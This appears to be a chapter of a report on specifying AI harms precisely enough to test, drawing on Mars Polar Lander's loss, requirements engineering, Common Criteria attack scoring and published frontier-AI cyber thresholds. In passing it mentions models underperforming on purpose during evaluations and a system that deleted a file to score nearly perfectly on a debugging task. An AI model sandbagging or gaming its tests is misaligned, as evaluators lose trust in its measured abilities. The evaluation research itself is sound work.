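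Their slides also contain a small traceability error. One slide lists four product requirements, numbered 1 to 4, but its matrix has entries for 1, 2, 4 and 5. The demonstration for the third requirement, about replacing units, appears beside number 4. This is probably just a numbering mistake, but because every row is filled in, a reader would have to compare the matrix with the list to notice it.

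### The loss of Mars Polar Lander

Mars Polar Lander arrived at Mars on 3 December 1999 after an eleven-month flight. It turned its antenna away from Earth for the descent, as planned, and nobody heard from it again. Lockheed Martin Astronautics was the main contractor, and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the programme for NASA. JPL set up a review board, which published its findings the following March in the *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000).

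The board concluded that the engines had probably shut down too early, about 40 metres above the ground. It couldn't be certain, because the project had saved money by sending no data during the descent. The board listed six other plausible failures, but it found the evidence for an early shutdown compelling and had "little doubt" that this was the probable cause.

The lander had three legs, each with a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The software had to cut the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The fatal sequence probably went as follows:

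1. At about 1,500 metres, the legs unfolded. The jolt made at least one sensor give a brief false signal of touchdown.
2. The software was already reading the sensors every 10 milliseconds. It got two "touchdown" readings in a row from the same leg, which was its rule for deciding that the lander had landed, and stored that result.
3. The false signal ended, but the software never cleared the stored result.
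4. At 40 metres, the software checked for faulty sensors by looking for any that were still signalling touchdown. The sensor had gone back to normal and passed.
5. The software was now free to act on a touchdown. It found the stored result and shut down the engines.

The lander would have been descending at about 13 metres per second when the engines stopped, and would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second (50 miles per hour).

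False signals of this kind were common, and in tests on the legs they typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more would always give two readings in a row. One between 10 and 20 milliseconds might, depending on timing, and a shorter one never would. After the loss, engineers twice unfolded the legs of a lander built for a 2001 mission, at temperatures like those on Mars. Both times, at least one leg produced a signal that would have shut down the engines.

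### The sentence that went missing

The project had a system-level requirement that should have prevented this. The engineers required the software to sample the sensors 100 times a second, and to start before the lander entered the atmosphere so that the load on the processor stayed constant. In the same requirement, they specified that use of the sensor data "shall not begin until 12 meters above the surface". The project later raised this to 40 metres. By then the legs would have finished unfolding and the false signals would have died away.

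The software specification carried over the sampling rate, the check for faulty sensors and the rule about two readings from the system requirements, but it left out the sentence about altitude. The board thought this omission may have led the programmers to let the software record a touchdown before 40 metres, and to see no need to clear the record at that point. The tests also followed the software specification, so nobody tested the missing requirement on the individual piece of software or on the whole system.

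Traceability is meant to prevent this kind of loss, but only if engineers trace each system requirement down to the software requirement that implements it. Tracing software requirements up to their sources wouldn't have exposed the gap, because a missing requirement has no link to follow. Even the downward check could have failed here, since the numbered system requirement contained several obligations and some of them did have counterparts in the software. Giving the sentence about altitude its own number would have made it clear that no software requirement corresponded to it.

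The altitude requirement had another weakness. The engineers wrote it to protect against failed sensors and possible false signals, but they mentioned neither in its text. The finished software did keep the engines from shutting down above 40 metres, but it then relied on a reading from earlier in the descent. A tester with only the altitude requirement might have confirmed that the engines kept running above 40 metres, then passed the software.

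The board's wording reflects this difference. It judged that a test of the altitude requirement "could" have caught the error, and that a test "would" have caught it if the software requirements had included protection from the signals at leg deployment. This is a strong reason for someone writing a harm statement to name the feared event alongside any threshold, because a test based on the threshold alone may miss the event.

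### Why the tests missed it

The project had several other chances to find the error. On 16 June 1997 a test of the legs revealed the false signals. Two weeks later the programmers and their colleagues went through the touchdown code, but the engineer responsible for the sensors wasn't there and nobody mentioned the false signals. The board suggested that the mechanical engineers may not have told the software team about the test results in time.

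In June 1998 the team unfolded the legs on the spacecraft itself with the touchdown software running. This was close to the test they needed. But the sensors were miswired because of an error in a drawing, so the software received no signal, even when technicians pushed up on the footpads to imitate a landing. The team corrected the wiring and pushed the footpads again, and the software registered a touchdown, but they did not unfold the legs again.

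The engineers also tested the software's response to a broken sensor by simulating one that signalled touchdown constantly. The software correctly ignored it and landed using the others. This gave them some confidence in the software, but they never simulated a sensor that signalled briefly and then stopped.

The last opportunity came a few months before the landing. After losing another spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter, in September 1999, JPL assembled more than 50 senior experts to work out what might go wrong with the lander. Their fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes, included a false touchdown signal. The experts then read Lockheed Martin's account of the software's design and testing and had no concerns. They accepted that account in place of a test for the danger they had identified. An AI evaluator who relies on a developer's summary of its safeguards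 takes a similar risk.

### What a full matrix can hide

The investigation board drew up a table of 45 functions that a prudent project would have verified at system level for the flight and landing. For each, it listed the method the project had used and whether the work was adequate. The entry for the touchdown sensing system has "Test" as the method and "No" for adequacy.

A complete verification matrix shows that the team has planned something for each requirement on the list, but the list may be incomplete and the planned tests may be poor. If the project's engineers had built a matrix from the software specification, they could have entered a method, a criterion and a successful test for every touchdown requirement in it. The matrix would have had no gaps, even though the altitude requirement was missing from the specification.

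Across the whole table, the board rated 30 functions adequate and 14 inadequate, and left one unassessed. The project had relied on analysis for 13 functions, and the board found fault with eight of them. It also found fault with five of the 27 tested functions that it assessed, so the word "test" in a matrix doesn't guarantee adequate verification. The higher rate of faults for analysis doesn't prove that it is the weaker method, since the project tended to use it where testing was difficult or expensive. The board urged JPL to return to the principle "test as you fly, and fly as you test", and to have senior managers approve any exception.

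Scukanec and van Gaasbeek's questions would have demanded much more than the word "test". For touchdown sensing, the answers might have been:

| Question | A possible answer for the lander |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To show that false signals from the unfolding legs do not shut down the engines |
| Method | Test of the flight software with the legs and sensors |
| Environment | Temperatures like those during the descent to Mars |
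| Special conditions | Correct wiring; software already sampling when the legs unfold; each run continues past the 40-metre point; a repeat after any change to the wiring or code |
| Success criterion | The engines run until a leg touches the ground, then shut down within 50 milliseconds |

The answers are easy to write with hindsight, and writing the first one required knowing about the false signals. But the leg engineers had known about those signals since 1997, and someone who had to state the purpose of the test would have had a reason to ask the engineers.

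An engineer eventually found the error by accident while testing the 2001 lander. The engineer pressed too early a button that simulated touchdown, noticed the mistake and let go. Later in the run, the software shut down the engines before the simulated landing. The 2001 team fixed the software by adding one line that cleared the stored result before each new check of the sensors.

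## What a statement of AI harm must specify before a test can be built

The design of Mars Polar Lander's software assumed that the sensors in the legs would signal twice in a row only after touchdown. This assumption was false while the legs were unfolding. Anyone who tests an AI model to learn about a harm relies on the same kind of assumption. *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), by the computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, explains where such assumptions belong.

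### The world, the machine and the link between them

Zave and Jackson distinguish the machine, the computer-based product a project will build, from the environment, the part of the real world that matters to the project. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary for students, repeats their definitions of three kinds of statement. A requirement expresses what the customer wants to be true of the environment. A domain assumption describes what the environment is like regardless of the machine. A specification also expresses a wish, but one that programmers can implement directly. Zave sums up their paper's view as being that requirements concern only the environment.

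A short formula connects the three:

K, S ⊢ R

K stands for the domain assumptions (or domain knowledge), S for the specification and R for the requirement. The sign ⊢ means "entails". If the world is as K describes and the machine does what S prescribes, then R must be true.

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, use the example of a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. A small computer controls the lock. Simplified a little, their example fits the formula like this:

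| Symbol | Kind of statement | At the zoo |
|---|---|---|
| R | Requirement | Nobody enters without paying |
| S | Specification | The computer locks the barrier whenever the number of pushes has caught up with the number of coins |
| K | Domain assumptions | Each visitor has to push the barrier before entering, and nobody can push a locked barrier |

The computer receives a signal for each coin and each push, but none when a visitor enters, so nobody could program it to obey R as written. S refers only to events that the computer can detect or control, and requires that pushes never exceed coins. By K, entries can't exceed pushes, so they can't exceed coins either. But if a child can climb over the barrier, K is false, and the software could pass every test against S while visitors got in free.

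In these terms, the town's sentence about arsenic in the water leaving the treatment plant is closer to a specification, and the residents' need for harmless tap water is the requirement. The link between them is the assumption that the pipes add no arsenic.

*The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation (2012)* treats R as the problem and any suitable pair of K and S as a solution. An engineer can therefore often make S easier to meet by assuming more in K. If the zoo assumes that its visitors are honest, it doesn't need a lock. The logic is still valid, but the zoo now relies on something it has good reason to doubt. An AI developer can likewise justify an easier test by making doubtful assumptions about attackers.

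Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, shows how a reasonable assumption can fail. An automatic handbrake releases when the engine speeds up, because the designers assume that this happens only when the driver presses the accelerator to drive off. But the engine also speeds up when the air conditioning starts, so on a hot day the brake might release when the driver doesn't want to move. Van Lamsweerde suggests that a wrong assumption may also lie behind a serious incident involving an Airbus A320 at Warsaw airport. The braking logic relied on the wheels turning whenever the aircraft was moving along the runway, which isn't true when the aircraft is sliding on a film of water. *tl;dr (2024)* points out that testing the software against its specification doesn't help when such an assumption fails.

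Van Lamsweerde's remedy is to suppose that each doubtful assumption is false and look for circumstances that would make it so. Engineers continue until the causes are specific enough for experts to judge how likely and how serious they are. He also separates laws of nature from assumptions about how people behave, and warns that assumptions tend to change as the world does. Threat models consist largely of assumptions about people, such as what attackers know and how well their targets defend themselves, so they need dates and regular review.

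### From failed tasks to a conclusion about harm

Suppose a developer wants to show that releasing a model meets requirement R, that the release won't make it more likely that a novice shuts down a water company's pumps. The developer can't cite a specification of the model's abilities, because they came from training and nobody designed them one by one. Instead, the developer cites a test in which the model failed to write code that moves through a network. Inferring R from this result requires at least three domain assumptions.

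1. Every route open to a novice passes through one step, which is getting from the company's office network to the computers that control the pumps.
2. Novices can't manage that step with the tools they already have.
3. A model that could get them through it would have succeeded at the test tasks.

If all three assumptions hold, the model's failure on the tasks means that it can't get novices through the step, and they remain stuck there. If the first is false, the model might help them by another route. If the second is false, novices can already manage the step, and the model might make attacks more common by speeding up the rest of the work. If the third is false, the failure may reflect a poor test. The test result can't establish any of these assumptions, so the threat model has to include them.

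Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list the assumptions behind AI evaluations more generally in *Declare and Justify*, including three for a model that already exists. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley.

Evaluators must first consider all the relevant threat vectors, meaning the ways the system could cause harm. Barnett and Thiergart think this may be possible for misuse by people, if evaluators can find every route that malicious people would find. They are more doubtful about AI systems that act on their own, which may find routes no human has thought of.

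A test that uses a proxy task in place of the dangerous one also assumes that a model cannot do the dangerous task unless it can do the proxy. If that assumption is false, failure at the proxy gives little reassurance. For example, an evaluator might test whether a model can break into a server through a software flaw. A model that fails might still help an attacker get in by writing an email that tricks an employee into giving up a password.

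Barnett and Thiergart's third assumption is that the evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability (elicitation). For misuse, evaluators can gain an advantage over the public by testing versions without safety training, or by training the model further on the task. For a model acting on its own, they have to get close to the limit of what it can do, but they may not know the best methods, and the model might underperform on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify the assumption when the model acts on its own.

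They list seven assumptions for forecasts about future models. Three are versions of the ones above, applied to precursor abilities, which evaluators expect to appear before the dangerous ones. The other four are that:

- the dangerous ability can't develop without the precursor;
- the gap between the two, measured in the computing power used for training, is wide enough for evaluators to notice the precursor in time;
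- evaluators are tracking everything that makes models more capable, including data and algorithms;
- their forecasts are accurate.

A model will probably write basic programs before it writes complicated code with a hidden back door. But two abilities could arrive together from a common cause, and Barnett and Thiergart know of no method for predicting how far apart they will appear. A harm statement that covers next year's models therefore needs many more assumptions than one about a model that testers already have.

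Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions, justify them and submit them to outside experts. They think development should stop if the justifications are inadequate. They support this with reasoning alone, and a reader can accept their list of assumptions without accepting the policy. Their condition for proxy tasks is also stricter than some decisions need. If the alternative route to the harm is slow and usually fails, a model's failure on the proxy task still suggests that the harm won't become *much* more likely. But this argument needs probabilities, and van Lamsweerde warns that it is much harder to argue from specification to requirement when the requirements are probabilistic.

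To conclude that the model is dangerous, the tester must instead assume that success at the proxy, together with what the attacker already has, is enough to cause the harm. Developers may accept a weak case for this assumption if they would rather add safeguards too early than too late. But Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict evaluations can restrict useful models and make people lose trust in the tests before a real danger appears.

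Narrowing the harm statement makes these assumptions easier to defend. An expert may be able to list every route open to someone with no security training, three months and a laptop, but could not do so for "anyone".

### How security engineers describe attackers

Security engineers have long written testable statements about people who want a system to fail. One of their tools is the misuse case. A use case describes, step by step, how someone uses a system to get something done. A misuse case describes the steps of a hostile person, such as a thief emptying other people's accounts through a cash machine, so that designers can find a step at which to stop the thief.

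Van Lamsweerde (2004), in *Elaborating Security Requirements by Construction of Intentional Anti-Models*, gives a more systematic method based on "anti-goals", obstacles that an attacker sets up against the system's goals. Analysts start from what the attacker wants and break it down until they reach actions the attacker could take. For the water company, "the pumps stop" might lead to "someone sends a stop command from a control computer", then to "someone reaches that computer from the office network". A tester can turn the last of these into a task for a model, but would struggle to do that with the first.

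The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, has a fixed form for threats. A threat consists of an adverse action that a threat agent performs on an asset. The agent may be a person, a group, a computer process or even an accident, and the author can add the agent's expertise, resources, opportunity and motivation. One of the standard's examples breaks down as follows:

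| Part of the threat | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent | A hacker with substantial expertise and standard equipment, whom somebody is paying |
| Adverse action | Copying files remotely |
| Asset | Confidential files on a company's network |

"Meaningful help with cyberattacks" has a sort of action but no agent and no asset.

The standard's treatment of assumptions also closely fits Zave and Jackson's formula. A product that meets its security requirements will counter the threats if its environment meets the objectives set for it. Evaluators test only the product and take the assumptions about the environment as true. The buyer has to make sure that they are. For instance, if evaluators assume that administrators won't behave maliciously, the buyer might put penalties for malicious behaviour in the administrators' contracts.

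Assumptions about the product itself are forbidden, because the evaluators are there to check its behaviour, and this rule is useful for AI threat models too. A threat model can assume that water companies keep their control computers on a separate network, as long as someone checks. "Users won't get round the model's refusals" is partly a claim about how well the refusals work, so it belongs in the test.

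The Common Criteria do not evaluate the choice of threats, so a product can pass against a list of unimportant ones. They warn that the usefulness of the results depends strongly on how well the author has defined the security problem.

### Scoring an attacker

"Substantial expertise" is vague, so evaluators also score how much an attack demands. The evaluation methodology that accompanies the Common Criteria (2022) standard calls this attack potential and assesses it by time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity for access, and equipment. Version 3.1 of the methodology (2017) assigns points for each factor.

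| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; a month 4; two months 7; three months 10; four months 13; five months 15; six months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Access | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; custom-built 7; several custom-built types 9 |

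The evaluator adds up the points. A total of 0 to 9 is Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High.

Suppose an attack takes an expert a month, with public information, easy access and standard equipment. It scores 4 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 11, which is Enhanced-Basic. If an AI model lets a merely proficient person do it in a week, the score falls to 1 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 5, which is Basic.

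The change could reverse a verdict. FMV, Sweden's defence procurement agency, explains that one level of evaluation, AVA_VAN.2, gives assurance only against attackers with Basic potential. At 11 points, evaluators would report the attack as a residual vulnerability, meaning a flaw that is too hard for those attackers to exploit, but at 5 points the same flaw would be within their reach. The methodology allows for something like this. When evaluators assess a product that includes an already evaluated component, they normally don't need to investigate the component's old, publicly known flaws again unless new technology may have made those flaws much easier to exploit.

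The scoring has limits as a model for AI threats. The points are conventions, and adding them up implies that an attacker can make up for a lack of skill with easier access or better equipment, which may not be true of a particular attack. The total measures only difficulty, so an attack that defaces a website and one that stops a city's water could score the same. Some evaluators adapt the factors to their products. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, lists access to samples of the device separately from the attacker's window of opportunity. People who assess AI models might similarly distinguish attackers who can only send questions to a model from those who have a copy of it.

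The practice of tying the verdict to a specified attacker carries over best. At level AVA_VAN.4, a product fails if an attacker with less than High potential could exploit any of its vulnerabilities. If only a stronger attacker could exploit a flaw, evaluators report it, but the product can still pass. They don't need to argue afterwards about whether the attack was realistic, because the level already defines which attackers count.

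### From a decision to a threshold

The Common Criteria start with a product and a list of threats. An AI evaluator must first decide which threats to test, and Gekker and colleagues set out four steps for doing so. Their example is insiders at infrastructure operators, but the steps apply more widely.

1. **Decision.** The evaluators find out who will use the result and for what. A result that experts will study can include details and doubts, whereas one that goes straight into an automatic rule has to be a clear yes or no.
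2. **Threat model.** They choose the threats and risk scenarios that matter for that decision. If there are no nuclear plants in the decision maker's jurisdiction, they can leave out attacks on nuclear plants.
3. **Critical capability.** They look for the abilities that would make the most difference to an attacker. These are usually bottlenecks, the hardest parts of the work, or abilities that let the attacker work on a much larger scale.
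4. **Threshold.** They set the level at which the ability becomes dangerous. This might be a test score, a number of vulnerabilities found from a list, or a description such as "high-school level".

The order matters because each step rules out work in the next. A team that starts with an existing set of hacking puzzles has, in effect, chosen the capability before the threat. Gekker and colleagues point to CSAW, a well-known hacking competition that evaluators have used several times to measure models' cybersecurity skills. Some of its challenges test general computer science, and one involves finding a way through a maze, so a good score on these is weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

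They argue that a usable threshold has three properties. Evaluators can measure it fairly conveniently. It corresponds strongly to the threat, so there is reason to think the harm becomes more likely once a model reaches it. And experts who look at the results will agree on whether the model has reached it.

Improving one of these properties can weaken another. A score on a multiple-choice test is easy to measure and resolve, but it may correspond poorly to the threat because a model can pick the right answer by guessing or elimination. One threshold Gekker and colleagues consider for their insiders is malicious code that standard security products would fail to detect "with high probability". This corresponds more closely to the threat, but experts could disagree about which products are standard and what counts as high. Gekker and colleagues then name the required products and a percentage,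 which makes the threshold easier to resolve.

### The fields of a harm statement

A harm statement needs seven fields before a tester can build a test from it. The Common Criteria supply the actor, the target and the outcome, and attack potential adds skill, time and resources. The route and its bottleneck come from the domain assumptions behind a failed test. The last two fields are a comparison baseline, which any claim about uplift needs, and the exact system to test.

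| Field | What the author states | What the tester can't decide without it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor and skill | Who would cause the harm, with what training and how many helpers | Whom to recruit for a study of uplift, or how much human guidance to give the model |
| Comparison baseline | The tools and knowledge the actor has without the model, as of a given date | What the control group may use |
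| Route and bottleneck | The steps to the harm, and the step that stops the actor now | Which tasks to set |
| Target and its defences | The kind of target, and the protection it has | What to build as a test environment, and whether detection ends the attempt |
| Outcome and size | The loss, and how large it must be to count | Where the task ends and what counts as success |
| Time and budget | How long the actor has, how much money and how many attempts | When to stop a run, and how many tries to allow |
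| System boundary | The model alone, or the model with its tools, internet access and safeguards | Which version to test, and what to connect to it |

Even a careful example can leave some of these open. In their insider example, Gekker and colleagues are specific about the actor, the bottleneck and the target's defences. They are less specific about the outcome, since they don't say how many servers the code must wipe or how important those servers must be. They mention a baseline as a possible way to set a threshold, but don't define one for the insider. They deliberately leave the number of runs and limits on the model's use of tools to the wider risk assessment, but somebody still has to choose them before the test can produce a verdict.

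The system boundary is easy to overlook because "the model" sounds like a single thing. Gekker and colleagues distinguish three kinds of risk that tests might measure. Absolute risk comes directly from the AI system. Marginal risk is the increase over what people could do with other technology and public information. Residual risk is the increase that remains when safeguards are in place and nobody gets around them. To learn whether a model needs safeguards, a developer should test it without them, because a capable model that refuses every request would look incapable. To learn whether the released product is safe, the developer must test it with the safeguards on, and separately test how easily an attacker could remove them.

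Internet access is a particularly awkward part of the boundary. In Gekker and colleagues' example, a tester wants to know whether a model can discover a weakness in some software. A model with internet access might look up a published weakness instead, but removing access means the test no longer resembles a real attack, since the attacker would normally be online. The right choice depends on how the feared attacker would cause the harm. If the attacker would exploit known weaknesses in old software, looking them up is part of the attack. If the harm depends on new discoveries, the tester needs software whose weaknesses nobody has published.

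The author can fill in a field broadly, with an entry such as "anyone" or "unlimited attempts". Broad entries make the test more demanding, but the tester knows what the author wants. If a field is blank, the tester has to guess, and an overworked tester will probably choose whatever is easiest to test.

Some entries may be too dangerous to publish, since an accurate account of a bottleneck could help an attacker get past it. Barnett and Thiergart demand publication except where it would alert malicious people to new threats. A developer can give evaluators the full statement and the public a shorter one, but then the public can't check whether the test matches the harm.

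### Stating the threshold as an ability to look for

Most fears about AI take the form "the model must not help someone do something." INCOSE's rule against using "not" in requirements applies here, because "not" usually means "not ever", and no finite series of tests can cover every question a user might ask.

Jackson and Zave's zoo example has the same problem on a small scale, because "No-one should enter without paying" is a negative requirement. They restate it as a rule that the number of entries must never exceed the number of payments, which an inspector can check at any time by comparing the two counts. The new wording also makes clear that a teacher can pay for thirty children and then send them all in, because payments and entries need not alternate. The rule still contains the word "never", but the computer can enforce it by locking the barrier at the right times.

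AI developers have no barrier as dependable as this, but they can reword the statement to describe the ability they fear, so that evaluators can look for it. Security evaluators already work this way. The Common Criteria methodology notes that much testing of a product's defences is "negative testing", in which the tester tries to disprove a claim that the defences hold. The evaluators list possible weaknesses and try to exploit them, up to the attack potential set for the level of evaluation.

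For the water company, the author could replace "The model must not help novices attack the pumps" with:

> With the model and its usual tools, a person with no security training can get from the office network of a typical water company to a computer that controls the pumps, within 30 days.

An evaluator can look for this ability, and anyone who sees it demonstrated will know that the model has crossed the threshold. The sentence still needs a baseline, a description of the typical network and a success rate. The author can now see that these details are missing and add them, whereas the negative sentence had no place for them.

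The change of wording doesn't make it any easier to prove that a model lacks the ability. If the evaluators don't find it, the developer still has to use the domain assumptions to argue from the failed search to "the model won't help novices". That argument is much stronger if five experts searched for two months than if the search lasted an afternoon, so the record of a negative result should include how many evaluators took part, how skilled they were, how long they spent, how many attempts they made and which versions of the model they tried.

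### Would two teams reach the same verdict?

The table of fields lists what to include, but not how detailed each entry must be. To check whether a statement has enough detail, an author can imagine giving it to two teams who can't talk to each other. Each team builds a test from the statement and runs that test on the same model. If the teams would probably reach the same verdict, the statement is detailed enough.

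The Common Criteria methodology has a narrower version of this idea. Evaluators must document a penetration test, which is a simulated attack, well enough for another evaluator to repeat it and get an equivalent result. They record the starting conditions, the equipment, each action and the expected results. Because the second evaluator repeats an existing test while the two teams have to design their own, the teams' agreement is better evidence that the harm statement is clear, and not just the test plan.

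Building two full tests would often cost too much. Instead, each team can answer Scukanec and van Gaasbeek's five questions, which cover purpose, method, environment, special conditions and expected results, and a third person can compare the answers. If one team planned to test novices on a network with no monitoring and the other included an alert security team, the author would know that the entry for the target's defences needed more detail. The teams should come from different organizations, since colleagues may agree only because they share unwritten habits.

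If the teams do run their tests, they will agree about a model that can barely write code, however vague the statement is. Testing a model near the threshold is more informative, but the teams may also disagree by chance. Suppose a model succeeds in exactly 10 percent of attempts, and each team makes 20 attempts and counts two or more successes as crossing the threshold. Even with identical tests, the teams would reach different verdicts about 48 percent of the time. The remedy is more attempts or a different pass mark, not better wording.

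Teams can also differ in how well they get a model to perform. If one team demonstrates the ability and the other doesn't, their results shouldn't be averaged, because a real success shows that the ability exists. The author should first check that the success was real. Gekker and colleagues describe a debugging task in which an AI system scored points for producing output identical to the contents of a certain file. The system deleted the file, output nothing, and received a nearly perfect score. They recommend working out in advance every kind of output that would pass, so that evaluators can be confident there is no easier way to pass.

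The check's most serious weakness is that a bad statement can pass it. Any two teams would reach nearly the same verdict on "The model scores above 80 percent on this list of questions," even if the questions had nothing to do with the harm. Two teams can also agree because both accept the same false assumption, just as every engineer testing the handbrake might forget the air conditioning. Agreement shows that a statement is clear enough to verify. To find out whether it describes the right danger, the author needs people who know the attackers and the targets to go through the domain assumptions one at a time and look for ways each could be false.

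## Published AI capability thresholds judged as requirements

AI developers publish policies that state which AI capabilities they fear. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates these policies to 2023, when METR introduced the idea and the first developer piloted one. Cybersecurity is a good area for comparing the thresholds in these policies because most large developers address it. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that by February 2026 every member had a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. It adds that thresholds for these risks can be hard to set and evaluate.

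### The wording of the cyber thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it removes bottlenecks that now keep attackers from scaling up, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" (fairly well defended) targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them (zero-day exploits) with no human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks when given only a goal. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework, but OpenAI still applied the April 2025 wording the following month.

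*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, by Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, collects the other developers' thresholds. The wording below for Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Magic is as the paper recorded it in January 2026.

The table rates each threshold on most of the fields a harm statement needs. "Yes" means a tester could fill in the field without inventing anything important, and "partly" means the wording narrows the tester's options. The ratings cover only the threshold itself, though a developer may specify some fields elsewhere in its framework.

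| Threshold | Actor | Comparison baseline | Target | Outcome | Quantity | System boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | No | Partly: "existing bottlenecks" | Partly: "reasonably hardened" | Partly: "end-to-end cyber operations" | No | No |
| OpenAI, Critical | Yes: the model alone | Not needed for the exploits | Partly: "hardened real-world critical systems" | Yes: "functional zero-day exploits" | Partly: "many" | Partly: "tool-augmented" |
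| Google, Cyber Uplift Level 1 | No | No | No | Partly: harm "at severe scale" | No: "sufficient uplift" | No |
| Amazon, Critical | Yes: undergraduate-level knowledge of attacks | Partly: public research and tools, with no date | Partly: "high-value vulnerabilities" | Yes: new flaws, found and exploited | No: "material uplift" | No |
| Microsoft, High | Partly: "low- to medium-skilled" | No | Partly: critical infrastructure, among others | Partly: "highly disruptive or destructive" | No: "meaningful uplift" | No |
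| Microsoft, Critical | Partly: "low-skilled", or "well-resourced and expert" | No | Partly: "hardened targets" | Partly: "major vulnerabilities" | No | No |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Yes: the model alone | Partly: black-market prices | Yes: a fully patched corporate network | Yes: ransom or theft of critical secrets | No: "significantly less" | No |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Yes: the model alone | Partly: black-market prices | Yes: popular software with the best protections | Yes: exploitation before defenders can patch | Partly: flaws that take experts a month | No |
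| Magic, Critical | Yes: an expert, or a talented undergraduate | Partly: the cost without the model | Partly: "critical infrastructure" | Partly: "breaking" it | Yes for one route: "at least 10x" | No |

Anthropic has no row because its current policy has no cyber threshold. Jackson and colleagues list one from version 2.2 of the policy, for models that could greatly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has four thresholds: two on chemical and biological weapons, one on misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one on automated research. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet California law.

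xAI had no cyber threshold in January either. It relied on what it called a "basic refusal policy" and planned to publish more thresholds tied to benchmarks later. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, does have a cyber threshold, which covers powerful operations against "unsecured or secured targets". That phrase doesn't rule out any target at all.

The system boundary column is the weakest. Only OpenAI's Critical threshold indicates that the model may have tools, and it doesn't specify which ones. The baseline column is nearly as weak, since no developer's cyber threshold dates the tools that an attacker already has. A cyber threshold could have a dated baseline, as OpenAI's High threshold for biology does in the same table. That threshold concerns help to "novice" actors relative to unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and it defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background.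 Anthropic does something similar in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, where it gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline.

### One attack and several possible verdicts

A real attack shows how much these gaps matter. According to an Anthropic investigation that Jackson and colleagues cite, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organizations in a month in early 2025. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access points, broke into company networks, collected passwords, wrote malware that avoided detection, stole data and wrote ransom notes demanding as much as $500,000.

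Suppose each developer had to decide whether a model that can do this has reached its threshold. Microsoft's High threshold looks like a near match because the attacker had little skill, but someone would have to judge whether the campaign was "highly disruptive". Amazon's threshold requires the model to discover new vulnerabilities, and Jackson and colleagues don't mention any. The answer for OpenAI's High threshold depends on whether the victims' systems were reasonably hardened, and the answer for Meta's Cyber 1 depends on whether their networks were fully patched.

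OpenAI published a second set of cyber levels in its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. The examples of Tier 1, the lowest level, include coordinated campaigns that affect multiple organizations. The examples of Tier 2 include the ability to automate existing attacks and carry out more of them. The extortion campaign fits both descriptions, so two careful readers could put the model in different tiers.

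### The Berkeley criticisms

Jackson and colleagues find five faults with the thresholds, and the table supports most of their criticisms of the wording. They object that developers leave qualifiers such as "meaningful", "material", "significant" and "reasonably" undefined. They also warn that the thresholds may keep moving as models improve, because a developer can always decide that the latest gain is not yet meaningful.

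They also criticise the scope of the thresholds, because developers often don't make clear whether they are judging a model's raw ability or how much it helps a particular kind of attacker. An evaluator who tests the model without a skilled user may then underestimate the danger. Their own comparison lists Google among the developers concerned with highly skilled attackers, although the threshold they reprint from Google doesn't mention attackers. This shows how easily readers can assume details that a threshold leaves out.

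They argue that most frameworks use the wrong baseline, comparing a new model with existing AI models instead of with people or tools that don't use AI. If each model adds only a little danger to the one before, a developer could accept a long series of small increases that add up to a large one. Fixing the baseline at the tools of 2021 prevents this, because it stays the same however many models come out. But as attackers get better tools elsewhere, a comparison with 2021 becomes a poorer measure of how much a new release adds to the danger today. A developer could report comparisons with both existing models and the tools of 2021.

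They also complain that developers treat thresholds as strict yes-or-no points, where risk managers in other fields would use probabilities. This complaint is less convincing as it stands, because a company eventually has to release a model or hold it back, and engineering tests also end in a pass or a fail. The Signal Corps rejected any aeroplane slower than 36 miles per hour, even though speed is a matter of degree. The cyber thresholds lack a success rate on which to base the decision. Meta's threshold requires a model to exploit vulnerabilities "reliably", and Magic's refers to a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure, but neither gives a percentage.

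The fifth criticism, that developers concentrate too much on novel and dramatic attacks, is now partly out of date. In January, Jackson and colleagues described a fully automated break-in to a well-protected network as a low-probability event. By September, OpenAI had concluded that one of its models could attack well-protected systems without human guidance. The rest of the criticism still holds. The extortion of 17 organizations involved familiar techniques, and a framework that covers only new ones could miss a large increase in ordinary crime.

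### The numbers that some developers give

A few developers do commit themselves to figures, and these vary a good deal in how easily anyone could test them.

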